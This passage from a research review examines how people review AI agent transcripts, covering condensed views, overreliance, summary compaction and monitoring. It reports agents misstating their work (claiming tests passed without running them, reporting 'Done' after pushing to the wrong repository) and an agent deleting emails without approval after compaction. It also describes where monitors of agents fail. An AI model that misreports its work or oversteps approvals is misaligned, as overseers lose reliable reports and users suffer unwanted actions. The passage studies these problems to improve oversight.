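METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do on their own, went further in February 2026 and had models judge a whole collection of transcripts with very little human checking. It wanted to know how much time coding agents were saving its staff. Seven staff members supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code from one month. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then decided which parts of the work had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do those parts without AI.

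METR divided these estimates by the time people spent, and found that tasks would have taken between about 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, partly because people also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped.

Staff checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 of their own, equivalent to 0.6% of the collection. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. For 26 of the 34, people estimated the time for their own sessions, so they already knew the context. For the other eight, one person looked only at the task descriptions and the resulting code changes. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well someone could judge a colleague's session from the transcript.

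METR did not separately check whether GPT-5 could distinguish successful work from failed work. The model tended to rate work as successful when the user left without complaining, though the user may have given up. It also rated each transcript in isolation, so it could count work as successful even if the user undid it in the next session. A reviewer would have to read both sessions to catch this.

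## User studies of condensed agent records

Condensing the record of an agent's run could save human reviewers time, and experiments can measure whether it also helps them judge the run better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three such studies on Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their condensed views made people somewhat faster but did not clearly help them recognise wrong answers. Other experiments from 2026 found larger benefits, mostly for people looking up facts about a run or explaining a failure they already knew about.

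### Returning to a run with the ordinary display

Magentic-UI's ordinary display lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots or a live view of the browser. In the first study, 12 participants each ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave each run and come back to it. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps. One said that after missing a moment, "it's hard for me to go back".

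Participants working with the agent made errors in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. The aquarium task asked how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them found the correct answer.

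The aquarium answer also depended on where the family lived, because Washington State residents pay a different price. The agent assumed that the family were not residents. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

In the one wrong food order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza. The log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Because the log itself was wrong, shortening it would not have helped, and the participant needed to look at the cart.

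Some participants noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another accepted five of six recipes as good enough, which is reasonable when the task is finding dinner ideas. Many looked mainly at the final result, which can leave out nearly everything the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) that coding agents' closing reports mention only about one action in eleven.

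### Three shorter views

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three condensed views:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The **citation view** justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The **requirements view** listed what had to be true of a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

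Participants imagined they were returning to a finished run and judged whether the agent's answer to a factual question was correct. They could answer yes, no or "insufficient information", and could open the ordinary display at any time. Eight had also taken part in the first study. Each view had its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

| View | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time per question |
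|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the requirements view but took a third longer. They went back to the ordinary display eight times from this view, four times from the flowchart and twice from the citation view. Several found the requirements list confusing without an account of what happened in the run. Participants may have caught more errors partly because the list made them return to the record.

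Differences between the questions could also explain the ranking. One wrong answer in the requirements view was a list of five gyms near a museum, three of which did not qualify. One in the flowchart view was a link to the wrong set of files for the dog genome, an error that is probably harder for a non-specialist to spot. With only two wrong answers per view, one difficult question could explain most of the gap. The scoring was also uneven, since "insufficient information" counted as right for both wrong answers in the citation view but for only one in each of the other views.

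None of the views made checking quick. Before each question, participants estimated how long it would take them to find the answer themselves, and the averages were between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes. Checking the agent's answer with the requirements view took longer. The measured times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so ordinary checks would be shorter, but they would still save only a modest amount of time over doing the work.

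On average, participants liked the requirements view best of the three displays and the flowchart least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the ordinary display came first because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

Overreliance means accepting a wrong result because the system or its explanation looks sound. The most common reason for it in the second study, given by six participants, was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

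One question was which Yellowstone hikes had recommendations from at least three people with children and high ratings from at least 50 reviewers. A sensible process is to find some hikes, open the reviews of each, check the ratings and count the parents who recommended it. An agent can follow these steps and still misread a rating or miss a hike, and the flowchart would look much the same as if it had made no mistake.

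A flowchart is better for finding missing stages than for checking whether the agent carried out each stage correctly, which requires opening the evidence. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether individual reviewers had children.

A reasonable process is good evidence only if wrong answers rarely come from one. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with correct answers and 80% of those with wrong answers. Among the reasonable-looking runs, the share with correct answers is

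0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

A reviewer who accepts all of them will still be wrong almost half the time.

The presence of evidence also falsely reassured some participants, who accepted the answer after seeing that the display had support for every criterion. Several did not open all the screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made the views by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was inaccurate, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a tick.

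Experiments on other kinds of AI advice found similar effects. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with a model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who knew that the AI lacked an important piece of information. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Shortening an explanation may therefore save reading time without making it less persuasive.

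### A combined view against the ordinary display

The third study tested a view that kept the full record and added the requirements, the assumptions and a short summary. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption opened the relevant text and screenshots.

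Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this view and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| Result | Ordinary display | Combined view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
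| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

According to counts inferred from the published averages, participants recognised no more wrong answers with the combined view than with the ordinary display. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary display.

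The study was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm. Assuming independent judgements, the true difference in recognising wrong answers could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The combined view's best result was a saving of 41 seconds (15%) when participants recognised a wrong answer, but the confidence interval also includes no saving.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, participants were much less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so doubt could have prompted a reviewer to check again. With the combined view, they were about equally sure of both. The interval for the rise in confidence in wrongly accepted answers only just excludes zero, and each average comes from 11 judgements. Still, the result is a reason to test whether a new display removes useful doubt.

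Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the conspicuous green ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts where an error would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Some wrong answers were incomplete, which made them especially hard to check from the evidence supplied. When asked which Apple directors had not held top executive posts when they joined the board, the agent named only one of the three, and evidence that she qualified did not show that two names were missing. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough.

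Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday use, so they would depend more on what the display contained. Redoing the task is also a poor way to check an agent that has sent messages or deleted files.

The runs were short enough to review in about four minutes, whereas a first reading in *TRAIL* took at least half an hour on average. A condensed view could save much more time on a longer record, but it would have to leave more out. Software would have to do the condensing, and it could make mistakes that the researchers avoided by working by hand.

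### Much faster answers to specific questions

The strongest evidence for condensed views comes from people who had a specific question about a run. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a flow diagram that marks failed actions in red and links each action to the full record. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five with the diagram and five with the ordinary log. They got 95% right with the diagram, taking 44 seconds on average, and 76% right with the log, taking 100 seconds on average.

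Yan and colleagues gave people a different task from the one in the second Magentic-UI study, which may explain why the flowchart did poorly there. They asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People asked to find an error do not have to decide whether there is one. Red marks also help only with actions that visibly fail. No action failed when the agent guessed a child's ticket price, and many silent defects in code also involve no failed action.

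*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) had eight people look up answers to quiz questions about long research runs, such as what the agent had spent its time on and which files it had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with a display that separated the types of activity, compared with 145 seconds with the agent's standard dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with the new display and 80% with the dashboard, though one very low dashboard score accounts for part of that gap. Because the quiz specified where to look, participants were probably faster more because the display was easier to read than because it helped them choose what to read.

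These savings could help someone who supervises several agents and needs to know what each has been doing. In the earlier worked example, a supervisor who spent six minutes rebuilding context and two minutes deciding could manage 3.5 agents. If a better display cut the six minutes by 38%, as *AgentGUI* did for its questions, the number would rise to about 4.5, and with the 56% reduction that Yan and colleagues measured, it would rise to about 5.3. But if the supervisor has to judge whether the work is right, the Magentic-UI results suggest the gain would be much smaller.

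Condensed views may be especially good at revealing faults in an agent's overall plan. *DiLLS* (2026) tested a display with three layers: the plans and their progress, the operations within each planned action, and the raw log. Twelve developers examined runs in which the multi-agent system Magentic-One had produced wrong answers. In 20 minutes, they reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layered display and 2.25 with the log alone. The advantage was clearest for bad plans and skipped actions, which is consistent with the participant's observation that the agent had never checked for children.

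The developers also agreed more often. Three developers examined each run with each display, and 58% of the failures were reported by all three with the layers, compared with 20% with the log. Some of this agreement may come from seeing the same labels, which were partly based on the agents' own assessments of their progress. One developer found that the agents had recorded progress while repeating an earlier failure. There was no answer key, so it is unclear how many of the extra failures were real or whether the developers' higher confidence (4.50 out of 5 instead of 3.42) was justified.

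Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, reported even larger gains from reports that combined a diagram, a written explanation and suggested fixes. Ten software developers took 3.0 minutes to understand a failure with these reports, compared with 8.4 minutes with the raw record. They identified the cause 89% of the time with the reports, 68% with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot, and 42% with the raw record. But the reports stated the probable cause, so the test partly measured whether people could repeat it. The paper's table also lists one planning failure out of 32, while its discussion puts the share at 43.8%. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the other experiments.

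### Helping people reject wrong answers

Showing reviewers the original source can make wrong answers easier to reject. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that marks the evidence for an AI's answer on the web page. On long, dense pages, it raised accuracy from 53% to 62%. For evidence in text, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% while the average checking time stayed at 70 seconds. People also detected more incorrect answers without taking longer.

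The combined view in Magentic-UI also included highlighted screenshots and links to websites, but participants did not recognise more wrong answers with it. This may be because an answer from a long run depends on several pages and on what the agent never looked for, whereas marks on one page can cover most of what a reader needs. The Magentic-UI study may also have been too small to detect an improvement of the size *PageGuide* found.

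Another approach is to give people reasons to doubt the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems to school leavers, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problems themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

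| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 46.9% | 67.7% |

The full reasoning made people accept more correct answers without making them accept more wrong ones, which is a better result than the paper's title suggests. But when participants found the reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct and were right in only 55.8% of cases, so a reviewer's feeling that an explanation helped is a poor test of whether it did.

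Participants shown arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often. Their rate was 7.3 percentage points lower than with the answer alone, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the difference could easily be chance. These participants also had no way to check the arguments, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work could check an objection against the record. For example, if the objection to the aquarium answer was that the agent never found the child's price, the reviewer could confirm this in seconds.

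Designers could also make people do some of the checking before they accept an answer. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompting people to think reduced overreliance, but people preferred less demanding systems even though they did worse with them. It also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when an explanation makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. A requirements view could combine these ideas by leaving each box empty until the reviewer has opened the evidence and decided whether to tick it. This would take longer than glancing at a column of green ticks, and reviewers might still click through without reading, so the design would need testing on wrong answers as well as correct ones.

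## Errors in model-written summaries

In some of these experiments, researchers condensed the agents' runs by hand. In everyday use, a language model writes the summary and can omit a decisive fact before the reviewer starts reading. The model may be the agent itself, writing a closing report, or a separate one summarising the transcript. Many agents also work from summaries of their own history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the record nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. This process, called compaction, is a useful test of summaries because a lost fact can change what the agent does next.

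### Four kinds of error

A summary can leave out a decisive step or instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before deleting any. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so a reviewer who read only that summary would have thought the agent was following its instructions.

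A summary can also overstate a finding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that was working on an app with no sound. An assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one audio stream might not be receiving any sound. The final report asserted that the stream "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing in the run had isolated it as the cause. Someone who trusted the report might replace that component and still have a silent app.

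Summaries can also repeat an agent's claim as fact. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. A summariser that relies on the agent's messages would repeat this claim. The planning agent in the Matplotlib repair made a similar error when it closed the task as tested.

Finally, a summary can separate a claim from its source. An agent described by Yang and colleagues sent a fix to a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older version of the program, and the new version had not started. A reader could have noticed this if the report had named the version. Similar losses are common when models condense their notes for later use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which 48 of 49 combinations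 of model and memory system kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how the claim could be used.

### How layered summaries work

When a record is too long for a model to summarise at once, software can summarise it in layers. OpenAI tried this on novels in 2021, using versions of GPT-3 that could take in only about 2,000 tokens. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe the procedure:

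1. A program splits the book into short sections.
2. The model summarises each section, aiming for between a fifth and a tenth of its length. It also receives earlier summaries from the same layer as context.
3. The program joins consecutive summaries, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarises the result.
4. The program and the model repeat the third step until one summary covers the whole book.

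Summarizing a book in layers let people give feedback on parts of the book they had not read, because they compared each summary only with the text the model had received. They could also trace a fact in the final summary back to the original passage. But someone who compares a summary only with the layer below cannot notice errors already in that layer.

A model summarizing a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* without the rest of the chapter misread a request for the main character's hand for a dance as a request for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues found that such errors built up from one layer of summaries to the next, and that people rated the whole-book summaries lower than the summaries at any single stage.

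They also point out that layers may handle a detail badly if its importance emerges only later, as in a mystery novel. Agent records contain many such details. In the website-building run described earlier, the directory change that failed at step 2 printed nothing, and the first error message came at step 23. A model summarising only the first few steps would have had little reason to mention the directory change.

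Anthropic used two layers of summaries to detect misuse when it launched Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a model first condenses each interaction from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, recording what the user wanted and any real-world effects. The model then reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports the overall pattern, with citations to representative interactions. This second layer can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. For example, a click on a website may be an innocent test or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers with thousands of clicks.

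Staff compared the first-layer summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. Judging whether an agent did its task correctly would probably require more detail. The second layer was harder to check because its conclusions are more abstract. If a user had 200 interactions, a 4% error rate would mean about eight inaccurate summaries. A reviewer could miss a single harmful purchase because of one of these errors, but would probably still notice a pattern of thousands of clicks.

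Later tools make the original record easier to reach. In *DiLLS*, readers can follow the layers down to individual operations in the log. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour across many runs, uses summaries of actions only to group similar behaviour. A bad summary may put an action in the wrong group, but people can still open the original data.

### What survives three layers

Suppose that each layer keeps a key fact with probability 0.9, whatever happened at the other layers. Three layers then keep it with probability

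0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

A reviewer may need several facts to make a judgement. Explaining the renamed-account run takes three passages besides the instruction. Each has a 73% chance of surviving three layers of summary, so the chance that all three survive is 0.73³, or about 39%. For a given fact to survive all three layers 95% of the time, each layer would have to keep it 98.3% of the time.

Assuming that each layer loses facts independently may be too pessimistic. If nine in ten facts are prominent enough for every layer to keep, and the first layer drops the rest, three layers keep 90% of the facts instead of 73%.

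Real data seem to fall between these extremes. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents recreate existing programs under three rules, one of which banned internet access. On average, the summary was missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If each compaction independently kept two-thirds of the rules, only about 2% would remain after ten. About a third remained, which corresponds to keeping about 93% at each of the nine later compactions.

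For these rules, the first summary did the most damage. The estimate is rough because it comes from only two programming tasks, and runs with ten compactions may differ from shorter ones.

An average also doesn't show which facts are most likely to be lost. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions about what not to do or how to work roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user gave in conversation may exist nowhere else.

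Different levels of a summary rarely contradict each other. *SciZoom* (2026), which tested summaries of scientific papers at several lengths, found contradictions between levels in at most 0.4% of cases. A low contradiction rate does not rule out omissions, because a fact missing from every level cannot cause a contradiction.

### How often summaries are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. In one trial, for example, a diabetes drug was "superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people, but LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment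 option".

In summaries of full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for experts. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a simple request for a summary. Summaries from the Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

These rates include mild changes, such as turning "was associated" into "is associated", and the models tested are now old. *SciZoom* used a different standard and reports a more favourable result. Its two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of what papers had contributed, and found 91.7% fully supported and none wholly unsupported. Models may therefore rarely invent findings but still often leave out the limits on them.

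Yang and colleagues checked coding agents' reports on their own work against the logs, using 435 reports from the SWE-chat collection. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, though it had often made real progress. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Sorting out such problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

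An accurate report can also leave out most of what a reviewer would want to know. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They had models use different versions of the record to answer 4,799 questions about 37 coding runs, on matters such as failures, decisions and remaining risks.

| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
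| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

A model wrote the questions, and some concern details that a supervisor could safely ignore. But the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 percentage points for questions that two models both considered relevant to supervision. In one run on the web framework Django, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of logging them out. Its progress reports did not convey this risk. The agent could probably have answered a question about it, but someone who read only the reports would not have known to ask.

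Two people examined a sample, and each estimated that more than half of the missing facts were about events the reports mentioned without enough detail. For instance, one report mentioned a test but not which scripts the agent had written for it or what each one did.

Reports may be especially misleading after a change of plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more closely its report tended to follow the plan instead of the log. A reviewer who checks the report against the plan could therefore be reassured by a match even though the agent did something else.

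A model's explanation may be wrong even when its result is correct. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), models interpreted the results of software checks. All 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence supported.

In another experiment, models wrote notes to help with later repairs. On one task, both attempts succeeded with each of two kinds of note, compared with one of two without notes. But the notes attributed the fault to a returned iterator, which marks a position in the data. In a later test, the iterator was correct in all 32 cases, while the arrays matched in only 20.

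Gao also tested parts of such notes on two tasks where the notes had already seemed to help. Repairs succeeded in all four attempts when the model was given only the proposed fix, in one of four with the full note, and in none of four without a note. The explanations may have misled the model, or the extra text may have made the fix less prominent. The exact success rates mean little with so few attempts, but a working repair is not enough reason to trust the note's explanation of the cause.

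### When a summary is good enough

The strongest argument for summaries is that nobody can read everything. The research run with 79 sub-agents, for example, would take about 680 hours to read. Without layered summaries, someone would have had to read a whole book to write or judge each summary, which Wu and colleagues estimate would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

Models are also good at summarising in many respects. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view that they have largely solved the problem, but acknowledges the findings behind it: people tend to prefer models' summaries to human ones, and studies have found fewer invented facts in the models' summaries. Compaction often does little harm to an agent's work. Salle and colleagues found that compaction frequency barely affected the scores of two models with large input limits, although an older model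 did worse on one benchmark when compaction was frequent.

The main argument against relying on summaries is that reviewers cannot see what is missing. They can check a false claim against the log, but nothing in the summary prompts them to look for an omission. Good results can also hide omissions. In the compaction experiments, the agents' scores held up even as the rules disappeared from their summaries.

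An omission may do little harm if the reviewer uses the summary only to decide which parts of the transcript to read first. It is much more dangerous if the reviewer relies on the summary to clear a whole run or approve an irreversible action, because one missing fact could reverse the decision.

### Which remedies have been tested

Links to source passages make it quicker to check a summary's claims. Anthropic's reviewers used citations for this, but Sumers and colleagues did not measure how much they helped. People checked answers more accurately when evidence was marked on single web pages, but there was no clear improvement in longer agent runs.

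Xu and colleagues, using models as readers, found that mentioning an event more explicitly in a report made no detectable difference. Adding evidence from the run raised scores by 18.9 points compared with adding a mention. This is a best case, because the experimenters used the reference answers to choose the evidence. Keeping information about a source can also prevent harmful actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which labelling each stored memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the unauthorised actions caused by losing that information.

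Links in a summary can't lead readers to facts the summary omits. Saying where to find the full record may not help much either. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history and told the agent where it was, performance did not improve. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified. This would expose the false "All tests pass", but they have not tested this method.

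A separate summariser should be less biased in favour of the agent's work, but it can still accept too many claims. In a sample of 99 claims from agents' reports, a model with access to the logs judged 67% to be supported, while a human coder accepted only 36%. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) advises against letting an agent judge itself, because an agent that ran its own file checks recorded some undeclared changes as clean. The paper also cites an experiment in which a review in a new session found more planted errors than a second review in the same session, but not significantly more than a single same-session review.

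Giving the separate process a narrow job seems more effective. Ordinary compaction kept only 17% of the instructions that Wang and colleagues planted in long records, while a separate step that only extracted such instructions kept more than 90%. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With only a simple request to find such claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These figures depend on the researchers' own labels, and the detector does not look for facts that the report omits.

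Requiring reports to state assumptions and gaps has shown some promise, again with models as readers. Xu and colleagues measured scores on facts that readers could not infer from elsewhere:

| Addition to the agent's reports | Score on facts readers could not infer | Median length, characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | No addition |
| Ordinary summary | 3.1% | 1,573 |
| Structured summary | 28.1% | 3,184 |
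| Summary aimed at common gaps | 60.2% | 5,694 |
| Summary aimed at common gaps, kept short | 11.0% | 1,461 |

Much of the improvement came with extra length, so the reports take reviewers longer to read. At the end of every run, the agents received a general request to assess the remaining risks, but after 30 successful repairs their reports still scored 34.8 points lower than the full record. An agent also cannot list an assumption it has failed to notice. Yang and colleagues recommend that each report state what it checked, under which conditions, and what remains unverified, but they have not tested whether this improves people's decisions.

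Reading a random sample of raw transcripts can reveal omissions that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's reviewers read a random sample of a user's prompts alongside the ones cited in the summary, but only after the summary had suggested misuse. They could therefore catch false alarms but not misuse by users whose summaries looked harmless.

A small random sample is enough to detect common errors. If 37% of reports contain a false or unsupported claim, the chance that five randomly chosen reports contain none is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. An organisation could learn within a few days that its summaries are often wrong, but it would still not know which of the unread summaries had left out something decisive. None of these studies measured whether reading a random sample improves reviewers' decisions.
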